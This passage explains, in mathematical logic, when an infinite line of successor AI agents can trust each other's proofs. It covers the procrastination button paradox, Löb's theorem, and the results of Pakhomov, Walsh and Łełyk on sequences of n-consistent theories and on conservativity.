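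Visser's theories all share a false theorem, namely that ZF is inconsistent (an inference from Löb's theorem). Suppose basic arithmetic proves that every theory in the sequence has this theorem. Then each theory proves that the next one has it, and so proves by reflection that ZF is inconsistent. A theory lacks reflection only if ZF really is inconsistent, and then it proves the inconsistency by calculation. So if basic arithmetic proves that every theory has the theorem, every theory does have it. Basic arithmetic can verify this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that every theory has the theorem.

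Discounting can keep the button goal within Π1. Suppose that pressing the button at step t is worth 1/2ᵗ. An agent at step 0 that wants to wait must prove that waiting is worth at least as much as pressing now. This is false, since waiting yields at most 1/2 and pressing yields 1, so a sound theory never proves it and the agent presses the button. (The example is an inference; the method of turning discounted utility into a Π1 claim is that of Fallenstein and Soares.)

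### Which kinds of trust can go on forever?

Trust can continue through an infinite sequence of sound theories if it is limited to Π1 claims, but not if it covers all claims. The problem already arises with Σ2 sentences, because the button proof uses reflection only for those. "Agent m presses the button" means that a certain proof does not exist, which is a Π1 claim, so "some later agent presses the button" is Σ2.

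Łełyk and Walsh describe the levels in terms of n-consistency. A theory is n-consistent if no true Πₙ sentence contradicts it. For theories with enough arithmetic, n-consistency is equivalent to both Σₙ-soundness and Πₙ₊₁-soundness. The following table shows, for each level, whether there is a computable infinite sequence of theories in which each theory has the property and proves that the next one has it.

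| Property | Equivalent to | Most complex claims that the parent can trust | Does such a sequence exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Π1-soundness | "The pressure never exceeds 100" | Yes |
| 1-consistency | Σ1- and Π2-soundness | "Every request is eventually answered" | Yes |
| 2-consistency | Σ2- and Π3-soundness | "From some step on, the pressure stays below 80" | No |
| m-consistency, m > 2 | Σₘ- and Πₘ₊₁-soundness | Claims with more alternations of "every" and "some" | No |

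Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay proved the first result, and Pakhomov and Walsh proved the second and third. Their proof of the third assumes that a sequence exists, instead of using a button, and removes its first theory, which leaves another sequence of the same kind. The soundness of the removed theory implies that it is consistent to assume such a sequence exists. The assumption therefore proves its own consistency, so it is contradictory by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

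The positive result for 1-consistency matters to designers who want more than safety. Łełyk and Walsh's general construction resembles Fallenstein's. A background search tries to confirm every Σ1 sentence that has a proof in a much stronger theory coded by a number up to n. Once the search has confirmed them all, Tₙ gains the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent. The search always succeeds if the strong theory is 1-consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh's original sequence is stranger because each theory adds a false axiom but proves no false Π2 sentence.

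An agent in such a line can trust its successor's proof that a shutdown routine will finish or that every request gets an answer. The combined construction also carries over to this level, because ACA0 is conservative for all sentences about numbers. (Both statements are inferences.)

The button goal belongs here too if agents search for a limited time. Suppose agent n presses the button after 2ⁿ steps if it has not found a proof that a later agent will. Then "Some later agent presses the button" is a Σ1 sentence. The first three steps of the paradox still work, so every Tₙ proves this sentence. These theories are 1-consistent, so the sentence is true. The paradox therefore becomes a theorem about proof length, because some agent n does not find its proof within 2ⁿ steps and presses the button.

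Antonio Montalbán and V. Yu. Shavrukov asked whether a sequence of 2-consistent theories could exist if its definition were not computable. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence, even though each theory still has a computable list of axioms.

- If the formula says which sentences are axioms of Tₙ, a Π1 formula can define such a sequence, although no Σ1 formula can. A device that solves the halting problem could therefore compute it.
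- If the formula picks out a program that lists the axioms of Tₙ, and each theory reasons about "whatever program comes next", a Π2 formula can define such a sequence but no Σ2 formula can. The halting device is then not enough.
- If each theory must prove that the actual next program is 2-consistent, and also that the formula picks out some next program, no Σ2 formula can define such a sequence.

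At the level of m-consistency, for larger m, Πₘ₋₁, Σₘ₋₁, Πₘ and Σₘ take the place of Π1, Σ1, Π2 and Σ2.

These exceptions offer the agents little. A parent has to prove facts about the program it will install, so a proof about a description that no program can evaluate doesn't help it. In the closed, deterministic world of the tiling model, the first agent's code determines every later agent, so the sequence of theories is computable and the table applies (an inference). For richer claims, even a non-computable sequence cannot continue forever. Pakhomov and Walsh show this for extensions of ACA0 and claims of the form "for every set of numbers X, ...", where the rest mentions no other sets. If each theory is sound for such claims and proves that the next one is, the sequence ends after finitely many steps.

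None of these limits applies to conservativity, which is transitive for every Γ. An endless line of agents can preserve Σ2 claims, such as "from some step on, the pressure stays below 80", even though they cannot all prove that the next agent's claims of this kind are true. The line also avoids the paradox if Γ contains the claim that somebody will press the button and T proves only true sentences in Γ. An agent leaves the button to others only after its theory proves that one of them will press it. By conservativity, T also proves this sentence, so the button gets pressed (again an inference).
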